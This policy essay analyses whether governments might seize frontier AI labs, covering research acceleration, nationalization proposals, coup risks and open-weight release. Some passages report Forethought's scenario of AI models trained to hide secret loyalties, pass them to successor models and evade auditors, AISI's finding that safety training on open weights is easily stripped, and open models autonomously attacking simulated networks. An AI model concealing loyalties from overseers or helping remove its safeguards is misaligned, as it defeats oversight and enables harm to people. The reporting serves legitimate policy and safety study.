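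METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model can complete in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a government that seized a model but could not improve it would soon have a much weaker model than its rivals.

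How much this matters depends on how long the government needs the model. Suppose a seized model loses half its value to the state every six months. Its value then averages 72 percent of the original over the first six months, but only 34 percent over two years. With these figures for r, V at 100, and b and c unchanged, seizure yields 62 for the six-month purpose and 24 for the two-year one, compared with 30 for buying access. A government that wants a model for one urgent cyber operation may therefore gain by seizing it, but one that wants a lasting technological lead does better by buying access.

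These figures are for a lab that produces nothing new after it is seized. If the lab can keep improving its models under state control, fast progress makes it a more attractive target. Whether it can depends on how much of the research AI systems can do, because a state can seize those systems along with the rest of the company.

### When AI does the research

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access to the company's internal data and estimated that its research was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

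Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace. The acceleration appears once unreleased models are included.

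Anthropic told METR that it wanted to redact confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, some of its most valuable knowledge can fit in a report and would help outsiders. A government could take that knowledge even if every researcher resigned.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, estimates how much help the researchers must be getting. A model's capabilities depend on computing power and methods, so for capabilities to advance twice as fast through better methods alone, methods must improve roughly two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. Each further improvement is also harder to find, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten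 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This does not mean that the company could lose nine-tenths of its researchers. As long as AI multiplies what people can do, losing a key researcher hurts the company more than it used to. But automation may also leave the company dependent on fewer people, which would make it easier to control.

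People were still doing much of the difficult work in late 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human researchers still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November. The company's agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

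METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Forecasts based on METR's measure put the length of tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time at 33 times what OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times the length at Google.

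A government that seized a lab in December 2026 would therefore get systems that could do much of the routine research, but it would still need people to decide what to work on, and those decisions rely heavily on tacit knowledge. jhallard's argument was still fairly strong then, though weaker than when the essay appeared early in the year.

It may not stay strong for long. Lifland and colleagues expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that date, but if it is even approximately right, r could rise quickly. In the worked example, with V at 100, a rise from 0.2 to 0.5 makes seizure the better choice.

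jhallard recognises this and considers it perhaps the most likely outcome over a longer period. A government could simply wait until the lab no longer depends on researchers who might leave, then take control through its board and executives. The essay calls this "nationalization by patience". It also doubts that politicians would be so patient, especially when they are worried about losing the lead to China.

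### Control without ownership

A government may have options between being an ordinary customer and taking the company over. The case for expecting soft nationalization is that states usually want particular things from AI, such as military uses, early access to new models, or assurance that a rival country cannot use them. Contracts, export rules and pressure can provide many of these. Ownership would add legal battles and the job of running the company, but little more that the government needed.

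The government can pressure an AI company in many ways, such as offering loan guarantees, speeding up permits for power supplies, granting or delaying researchers' visas, and writing rules that burden one company more than another. jhallard notes that funding is the quickest of these tools, but that frontier research depends more on people, hardware and fast iteration than on money. Hostile regulation can slow an uncooperative lab, but the government cannot easily use it to make a cooperative lab better.

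The June export order supports the case for soft nationalization. The government got Anthropic's commitments on security and early access without buying shares or managing its researchers. The Pentagon was less successful, because Anthropic kept its contract limits.

Critics reply that this treats AI as an ordinary technology. If officials became convinced that superintelligence was close and would decide which country was dominant, they would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles rather than leave the most important decisions to a private board. Supporters of the soft nationalization view can answer that control would still matter more than formal ownership, and that governments would probably try their weaker powers first. The two sides might then disagree mainly about what to call the result, since a company that needs official permission for every important decision has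 little independence left.

In the example, suppose that pressure costs the state 2 and raises the share it can get without seizure from 0.3 to 0.45. When V is 100, pressure yields 43 and seizure yields 40, so the state would stop at pressure. When V is 300, pressure yields 133 and seizure yields 140, so the state would seize. Soft nationalization can therefore postpone seizure without ruling it out, particularly if the state wants something that only full control can provide.

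Government pressure also changes the industry. Officials can see benchmark scores and compliance forms, but cannot easily tell which team will have the best ideas next year. jhallard worries that labs will compete to please the government instead of building better models, much as defence contractors put factories in the districts of influential politicians. Strong demand from ordinary customers would limit this, because they would still pay for the best product.

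### Denial and other complications

The example counts only what a state gains by using the technology itself. A state may also want to deny it to others, including a foreign rival or the company. If denial is worth 20, seizing yields 60 instead of 40 when V is 100. If denial is worth more than 40, the state gains even if the lab is useless to it afterwards, so warning officials that the researchers will leave would not deter them. But denial justifies seizure only if less drastic methods would fail. An export ban might keep a model from foreigners just as well, although it would not protect the weights from spies or stop the company from using its own model.

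The example also assumes that the state makes its decision at a single moment. A state that expects the technology to spread may act early, even if doing so has serious drawbacks, because it will have less to gain by acting later. This is pre-emptive seizure. A state may instead wait in the hope that the company will become easier to control.

Officials will not know r in advance either. They can count chips and copy files, but they will learn how much the lab depended on particular people only after those people leave. If they think of a lab as a collection of assets, they will overestimate r and may seize a company they should have left alone. So even if jhallard's argument is correct about the consequences of seizure, it could still fail to prevent it.

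Seizing one lab would also affect the others, because investors might withdraw from the whole industry and researchers might look for work abroad. A careful government would count these losses in c, but a president near the end of a term might leave them out because the successor would bear most of them. V also depends on who makes the decision, since it measures what the technology is worth to them, and they may value it for reasons the public does not share.

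## Whether state control of frontier AI is a harm to prevent

A government can gain from seizing a lab while the public loses, but the public could also benefit. The case for preventing seizure by releasing weights, spreading development or strengthening companies' legal protection rests on the assumption that a state would be a worse holder of the technology than its present owners. Not everyone agrees, and in 2026 several well-known Americans called for the government to take over AI companies or large parts of them.

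### Who answers to voters

Voters can replace a president but have no say in who runs OpenAI. Senator Bernie Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that a handful of billionaires should not control a technology that will change everyone's life. He also thinks the public has a claim to the profits, because the companies trained their models on books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without asking or paying the people who produced them.

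In June 2026 Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. It would cover AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Fortune, 2026). The resulting fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Because the companies could not refuse, this is appropriation in the form of a tax.

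Sanders first proposed that the federal government would vote the shares. The bill instead gives the votes to a seven-member commission. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. This would make it harder for a president to run the companies through loyal appointees, though much would depend on whether the president could dismiss the commissioners.

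In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier support the senator's aims but prefer other methods. They too worry that a government will go easy on companies whose share price it profits from. They point to Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held the government back from climate action. They would rather tax data centres' energy use and have governments build public models to compete with private ones, as Switzerland has done with Apertus. But Apertus is well behind the best commercial models, so it gives the public an alternative for some ordinary uses but no control of the frontier.

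In August the same two writers supported nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandoned them. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the companies' research teams into national laboratories under congressional oversight and running their data centres like public water or power utilities. This plan avoids the objection to the senator's, because a public laboratory has no share price to protect.

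Anthropic's share offering was a success, so investors had not abandoned it by December. If a lab did fail, its owners might be glad to hand it over, so the takeover might not be a seizure. The weak point of Schneier and Sanders's plan is pay. They want civil service salaries and accept that dissatisfied researchers would leave, as some of Power Jets' engineers did when they faced becoming civil servants.

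Voters can also control companies through legislation, without owning them. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the policy analyst Adam Thierer prefers broad taxes and general rules, which leave companies free to compete. He expects public ownership to damage innovation and free speech, because officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop.

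However, legislation is slow, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that AI may change too fast for rule-writers to keep up, leaving much to the judgement of the people in charge. This is a good argument for having public officials close to the decisions, but Bostrom thinks regular meetings or government representatives inside the company could achieve this without nationalization.

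### Weapons in private hands

Other supporters of state control argue from the technology's danger. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls it a weapon of mass destruction and wants the government to take it without paying the owners. Ackerman cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Ackerman also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. On Ackerman's account, the bill would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

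The Cairo Review argues more calmly that when Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking ability, it accepted that some capabilities are too consequential to treat as ordinary products. That makes it hard to explain, in the Review's view, why a company should decide who gets them.

These are good reasons for public limits on dangerous models, but weaker reasons for public ownership, because private companies already build America's missiles and military aircraft. As Bostrom points out, the government controls those companies by being their main customer, regulating them closely and placing its own employees in their factories. Unlike a missile maker, however, a lab that supplies a model to the army keeps a copy for its own use, and controlling the army's copy does not limit what the lab can do with its own.

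Ackerman's proposal to use the Defense Production Act also has a legal problem. The Act lets the government compel companies to act but not take their property, and the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes.

### Slowing down for safety

A lab that is slightly ahead can't easily stop to test its models, because a rival may overtake it. A single public project would have no domestic rivals. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, sees this as a major advantage. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) argues that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable while AGI was rapidly improving itself. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people can.

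*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out what a government project would need to stop when it should. The project would decide in advance which risks halt development, and let technical staff as well as leaders call an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the developers would have to show that continuing was safe. A board of technical experts would approve or reject the training of new models, and Congress would make the board's decisions binding.

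An actual project might have different priorities. In 2024, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, a US government commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Officials who had promised to beat China would find it hard to defend a pause. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal American models. On jhallard's estimate of the American lead, a pause of more than seven months would end it unless China paused too.

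### If one project outgrows every other

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives another reason to prefer a government-led project. If the first AGI improved itself so quickly that its owner could soon overpower everyone else, whoever controlled the project would in effect govern the world. Democratic government is the best system anyone has tried for restraining political power. Company boards were not designed for that purpose, and a chief executive with an obedient AI might ignore the board.

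But the same analysis gives a reason to leave development private. Forethought thinks a company is less likely than a government to achieve world domination, because the company's own government has far more force and can take it over. A government project has no such authority above it. Private development would therefore make world domination less likely, while democratic public development might make it less bad if it happened.

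Forethought prefers a coalition of democratic governments, whose members could restrain each other if one became authoritarian. It also expects that a government would step in anyway once a private lab became powerful enough, and that a project set up in haste would probably exclude other countries. It presents these views as following from taking the world-government scenario seriously, and leaves open whether a government-led project is best overall.

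### Coups with fewer accomplices

Even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants to carry out orders. Established democracies rarely have coups, partly because soldiers expect each other to remain loyal to the elected government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. Developers could train systems to appear loyal to the state while serving someone else, and to pass this secret loyalty on to the models they help build. Or a small group could keep the best AI for strategy, hacking and weapons design to itself.

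One of Forethought's scenarios begins when a head of state puts all frontier development under a new agency, citing national security. He then uses exclusive access to the agency's AI to win elections, watch the population and prosecute opponents. After staging a cyberattack and blaming it on a foreign country, he claims emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

The scenario is speculative and assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at political strategy and persuasion. Frontier models were already exceptional at hacking in 2026, but soldiers and officials were still human and could refuse orders. Concern is warranted in advance because a government could acquire the AI long before anyone knew whether it would be used this way.

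Company leaders could attempt a coup too. Forethought considers them the most likely people to plant secret loyalties in AI models, because they control training. But they start without an army, while a president who seized the leading lab would command both the state's forces and the best AI. Bostrom therefore sees an advantage in keeping the company and the government separate, so that each can block the other. Anthropic blocked the government on a small scale when it refused the Pentagon's terms, though the Pentagon could turn to other labs.

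### One project or several

If a government seized one lab, the lab's competitors could carry on, so the seizure alone would not create a single national project. But the government might then merge or close the other labs to pool their chips or protect its secrets.

Forethought compares one Western AI project with several and expects a single project to concentrate power. Competing labs have the expertise to expose each other's misconduct, and they want to sell good models to everyone else. A single project would have no competitors to expose its misconduct and less reason to share its best AI. It would also probably be closer to the president, who can supervise one project more easily than five. The government could let many companies sell access to the project's models, but it could later withdraw that permission.

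A single project would have fewer systems to protect from spies and more government help with security, but it would also attract more determined attacks. Forethought finds it very unclear whether centralising development would be good or bad, but tentatively thinks it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

Secrecy would make a single project harder to restrain. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death. A modern project could have stronger oversight, such as the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. But Forethought doubts that formal rules would restrain a project that had become enormously powerful. Its coup analysis adds that outsiders might be unable to check the models for secret loyalties, because those inside the project would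 know far more than any auditor about how to hide them.

### People outside the country

Elections give Americans some control over a national project, but the other 95.8 percent of the world's population would have no vote. Bostrom compares this with stock ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything.

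If the 4.2 percent of people who live in the United States held equal shares in a national AI project and everyone else held nothing, the Gini coefficient of ownership would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that global stock ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure, ownership of a company whose shares anyone could buy would be slightly more equal than ownership of an American national project, even though wealth is very unequally distributed.

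The first figure overstates how equally a national project would spread influence, since some citizens have far more influence over their government than others. The second is an estimate, which Bostrom reached by raising the coefficient for all wealth, 0.889, because financial assets are more concentrated. The estimate also covers stocks in general, while founders and early investors may own much of an AI company and have extra votes.

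In financial terms, the gap would be easy to close. If the United States kept 95 percent of the project's profits and divided the rest equally among everyone abroad, the coefficient would be 0.95 − 0.042, or about 0.91, which is within Bostrom's range for stocks. Forethought's plan for an international project would go further, reserving 10 percent of its equity for countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves.

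Influence is harder to share. Under the same plan, the United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could decide most matters alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds. Bostrom's comparison is therefore more convincing as an objection to a purely national project than as an argument for private ownership. People too poor to buy shares would have no vote in either case.

### Four invented cases

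Suppose Congress debates a takeover of the country's leading AI lab for a year, then passes a law to buy it at a price set by a court. The law creates an independent board, lets members of both parties see the lab's secret work, and expires after five years unless Congress renews it. The purchase might be a mistake, but it is hard to argue that anyone should be able to prevent it, because the owners receive fair payment and voters can remove the lawmakers responsible. The greater danger comes later, when another president inherits the lab. Forethought's coup scenario could begin just as lawfully, so even a lawful purchase needs continuing limits on how the state uses the lab.

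Suppose attackers use a lab's model to shut down hospitals, and the president sends troops to the lab's data centres, although no law clearly allows it. The emergency is real, and Congress may need weeks to act. In 1952 the Supreme Court took less than two months to end Truman's seizure of the steel mills, and the owners got their mills back. But returning a model would not undo its seizure if officials had copied it.

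The Cairo Review also expects government control to grow more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. After the June export order, it was still unclear who had authority to decide whether a company could release a model. An emergency order would be easier to defend if it expired within days, allowed officials to use the model only to stop the attack that prompted it, and let courts and Congress review their actions. Without such limits, the order is a harm even if the president means well, because later presidents could use it as a precedent for worse reasons.

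A president who is about to lose an election might order a lab to supply a model that can track opposition organisers, and then use AI systems to replace officials who refuse to help. The democratic case for state control depends on voters being able to remove the government, so it does not support a leader who is trying to stop them. State control in this case is clearly a harm to prevent. But the president would not need to seize anything if a lab were willing to help, so preventing seizure would remove only part of the danger.

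Suppose a company's AI runs the tax office, the power grid and much of the army. The government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, and its chief executive threatens to turn everything off. In Forethought's more extreme version, the chief executive orders robots to build an army of tiny drones and takes over the country. Seizure may be the state's best defence in such cases, and making it impossible would be harmful. Seizure could still come too late if the army's software had been secretly designed to serve the company. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers, which would weaken such a threat in advance.

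### Blocking unlawful seizure and blocking every seizure

Blocking only unlawful seizures has quite different effects in these cases from blocking all seizures. A seizure is lawful here if the legislature has authorised it, the owners receive any compensation they are due, and courts can review it.

| Case | Block only unlawful seizure | Block every seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Statute with payment | Allows the takeover | Overrides an elected legislature |
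| Emergency order | Stops it unless existing law allows it | Stops it even if the danger is real |
| Leader evading elections | Forbids it, but the leader may disobey | Stops it |
| Company dominating a state | Lets the state defend itself lawfully | Protects the company |

Legal protections can distinguish between seizure by a leader who ignores the law and seizure by an elected legislature, but they restrain only a government that obeys the courts. Physical and technical obstacles still work against a leader who ignores the law, but they usually obstruct an elected legislature too. For example, if a lab's weights are already online, neither the leader nor the legislature can gain exclusive control of the model.

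Some designs combine the two. In Forethought's international project, each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds would have to agree before anyone could unlock the weights. A national version could divide the keys among Congress, a court and the company. A president could then not unlock the model alone, but a takeover with broad support could still go ahead. But a lab has to unlock a model to run it, so a president who seized the data centres while it was running might not need the keys.

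## Whether seizure risk favours releasing model weights

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on the Trump administration's AI action plan, argued for open release in March 2026, in the week the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, he told the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that governments and citizens were bound to fight over AI. People will depend on it in daily life and use it to speak and to challenge those in power. The government has real security concerns, but Ball thinks it will also want AI simply to gain power. He called open weights "the insurance policy" because he thinks citizens need a fallback in that fight.

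Lambert builds open models at the research institute AI2. He asked why any country or company would let a single American company, or the American government, control its access to such a powerful technology. Neither man set the argument out formally, but it needs four premises:

1. Nobody can recall published weights.
2. No state can therefore monopolise the model or withdraw it from its users.
3. Open models are good enough for this to matter.
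4. The protection is worth more than the harm from added misuse.

Open release, which Ball treats as insurance, leaves the public with models they can use after a seizure. A more ambitious version of the argument is that open release also makes seizure less likely, because a state gains less from seizing models it can already download.

### Copies last, but they need hardware

The first premise is true of the files themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. An order like the one against Fable could not reach copies on users' own machines, just as the government could not retrieve PGP.

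But a large model needs far more hardware than PGP did. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Just storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Lambert guessed that a system built on a two-trillion-parameter model might need 80 servers and people who knew how to build the software around the model, and might cost $100,000 a day to run.

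Most users would have to rent this hardware, and a government can order a cloud company not to host a model. Governments can also control who gets the chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the US and China have about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The new rules also limit remote access to advanced American chips (ABC News 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

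Controlling hardware becomes less effective over time. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. An individual can therefore expect to run a model as good as today's best at home eventually, but not in time for a crisis this month.

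A ban would also most easily cut off the people the insurance is supposed to protect. Hospitals and software companies would obey the law and delete the model, while criminals would keep it.

Release also protects only the model already published, so a user who relies on open release needs a developer to keep publishing. Meta pioneered open release among large American companies, and Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models, but in the spring of 2026 both kept important new models on their own servers. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without receiving its weights.

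### The state gets a copy too

Open release stops a state from being the only holder of a model, but it also gives the state the model without negotiating for it. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, note that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models. It could have kept using them even if every large AI company had refused to sell to it.

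The state can also remove a published model's limits. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but AISI finds that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic because it needed the company to lift its restrictions on Claude. If an equally good model had been published, the Pentagon would have needed neither a contract nor the Defense Production Act. A licence might forbid military use, but the developer would struggle to enforce it against an army running the model in secret, as Pollen and Isherwood found with their gun-aiming system.

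Releasing model weights benefits a company that doesn't want the government to give it orders. The military gets a model that no supplier can switch off during an operation, so it has less reason to compel anyone. But release serves citizens who fear mass surveillance poorly, because they get the same weights as the government without the data centres and police records it can use with them.

The premise about monopoly is therefore only half right. Open release protects users against losing access, but it does not limit what a government may do with its own copy. Many people outside the United States had reason to fear losing access after the June order. Ball had already met foreign officials who worried that a president angry with Brazil, say, might turn off public services that ran on American models. He expected American businesses to share this fear, because a government can regulate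 any commercial relationship with a model's supplier. *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in July that the restrictions had increased business interest in open models.

### How far behind open models are

The best open models trail the best closed ones by several months. The estimates vary with what they measure:

| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
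| Cyber capability, models released up to June 2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Cyber capability, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | 8–10 months |

Epoch AI compares the general gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The last two estimates come from *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong. Developers can tune a model to do well on tests whose questions are public, so the private benchmarks probably better indicate how a model handles new work. Ball also suspected that benchmarks understated the American lead, because American coding agents seemed far better to him in practice.

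A lag of the same number of months leaves open models further behind in capability when AI improves faster. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, which is METR's rate, an open model four months behind the frontier can handle tasks a little under half as long as a frontier model can, and one nine months behind can handle tasks less than a fifth as long.

These gaps affect whether a state gains by seizing a lab. In the earlier example, with the technology's full value V at 100, seizure gave the state 40 and buying access gave it 30. If a free model is worth 0.6V, the state gets 60 without seizure, so it does better not to seize the lab. If the free model is worth only 0.35V, the state gets 35, so seizure is again the better option. Seizing the lab and using the free model are equally good for the state when the free model is worth 0.4V.

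Suppose, as before, that a model loses half its value to the state every six months. An open model four months behind the frontier would then be worth about 0.63V, and one nine months behind about 0.35V. Open release would deter seizure as long as the gap stayed under about eight months. Most estimates in the table are below that threshold, but the one from private benchmarks is at or above it. The eight-month figure depends on invented numbers, but the example shows why a modest change in the gap could decide whether open models deter seizure.

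### Who would pay to close the gap

Ball was "fairly bearish" about open models over the next five years, though he was optimistic in the long run. He expected the leading American labs to widen their lead because they had more computing power and data, and could use their own models to speed up research. He thought India's plan to rely entirely on open models behind the frontier was a bad bet.

Lambert's main worry was how to fund open frontier models. Companies sometimes give away one product to sell more of another, but he doubted that anyone would give away one that might eventually cost a trillion dollars to make. AI2's budget of roughly $100 million paid for decent models but not frontier ones. He thought the money might come from a billionaire, or from many companies that each paid a small share. Ball suggested sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds. Ball also thought the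 Pentagon's attack on Anthropic had made a global consortium more likely, although he disliked the idea and Lambert expected it to produce worse AI.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants public and charitable money to fund a research commons that would give academics frontier-scale computing power. But he concedes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest labs. He hopes scarcity would push its researchers toward methods the labs had overlooked. That may produce good science, but it is a weak reason to expect open models to stay within eight months of the frontier.

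Open models may also get part of their quality from closed ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation helped produce Kimi K3, and American officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that Anthropic complained of distillation on an industrial scale in October and introduced new defences against it. If open models depend on distillation, a government that seized a closed lab and cut off outside access would also slow the development of the open models that people were counting on as a substitute.

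### Relying on Chinese releases

The leading open models in 2026 came from Chinese companies. Duffy reports in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that by early March, Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Anyone who uses them to escape the American government's control depends on the Chinese government to allow the next release.

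Beijing showed that it might not always do so when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models and agents, on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a model abroad if the model contains restricted technology, but not providing access through websites, apps and APIs. Open-source exports would get simplified licences, and the rules would not apply to technology that was already public. Companies had to register certain transfers immediately, while the public could comment until 15 November. Beijing does not seem to have issued final rules by early December.

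The exemption for public technology reflects the fact that nobody can recall published weights. The draft targets models that companies have not yet released. It would let foreigners keep using a Chinese model on Chinese servers, where Beijing can cut them off later, but would place more controls on getting their own copy.

So far Beijing has let releases continue. On 22 October, a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration for open release and overseas licensing (ChinaTechNews, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account added that companies could keep selling their products as usual (quoted in Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). In her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke interprets the proposal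 as a signal that Beijing could stop the releases if it wanted to.

Chinese policy on open models had been mixed for some time. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping's July speech in favour of open source also called for security and "controllability", and argues that the government has not yet decided how to balance these aims. The same month, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Ball doubts that Beijing would keep giving models away if it believed AGI was near, which is when people elsewhere would need them most.

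### American limits on open models

Washington could also restrict American use of the same models. ChinaTechNews's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), summarising an Axios report from July, reports that officials were considering purchasing restrictions, security warnings and regulatory pressure to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would in effect have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology.

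According to Zhou, the government had not done this by mid-October. It was relying on bans in government purchasing and on efforts to strengthen American open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* adds that the White House's voluntary system for reviewing frontier models' cyber risks reportedly did not cover open ones. In June, American businesses could still download Chinese models even while the government's export order kept Fable offline.

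Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models to countries without a frontier lab of their own, but only alongside other measures, such as negotiated guarantees of access and shared regional computing. They consider open models more capable and "more politically exposed" than people usually assume. Each government can restrict future models, but as long as American developers also publish good models, both governments would have to act to cut off the supply entirely.

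### Kimi K3 and the cost in misuse

The protection is worth having only if it outweighs the harm that people do with open models. The best evidence on this is the July assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets toward a working attack. The Last Ones is a simulated company network that a model must break into in 32 steps. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the strongest open model in June.

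| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Much higher |
| Full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | Not reported | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier but considerably better than the previous leading open-weight model. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

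The simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. These features make the result look more alarming than it would be against a well-run company. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is also based on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the scores of other models.

However, the testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Ordinary criminals would have to get past those safeguards, but they could use Kimi K3 without restrictions. The closed models' practical advantage for criminals is therefore smaller than the scores suggest, and in some cases the open model may be more useful.

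Open models can also be very cheap to use, so a criminal can afford many attempts at an attack. AISI estimates that a full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

The July results soon looked dated. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

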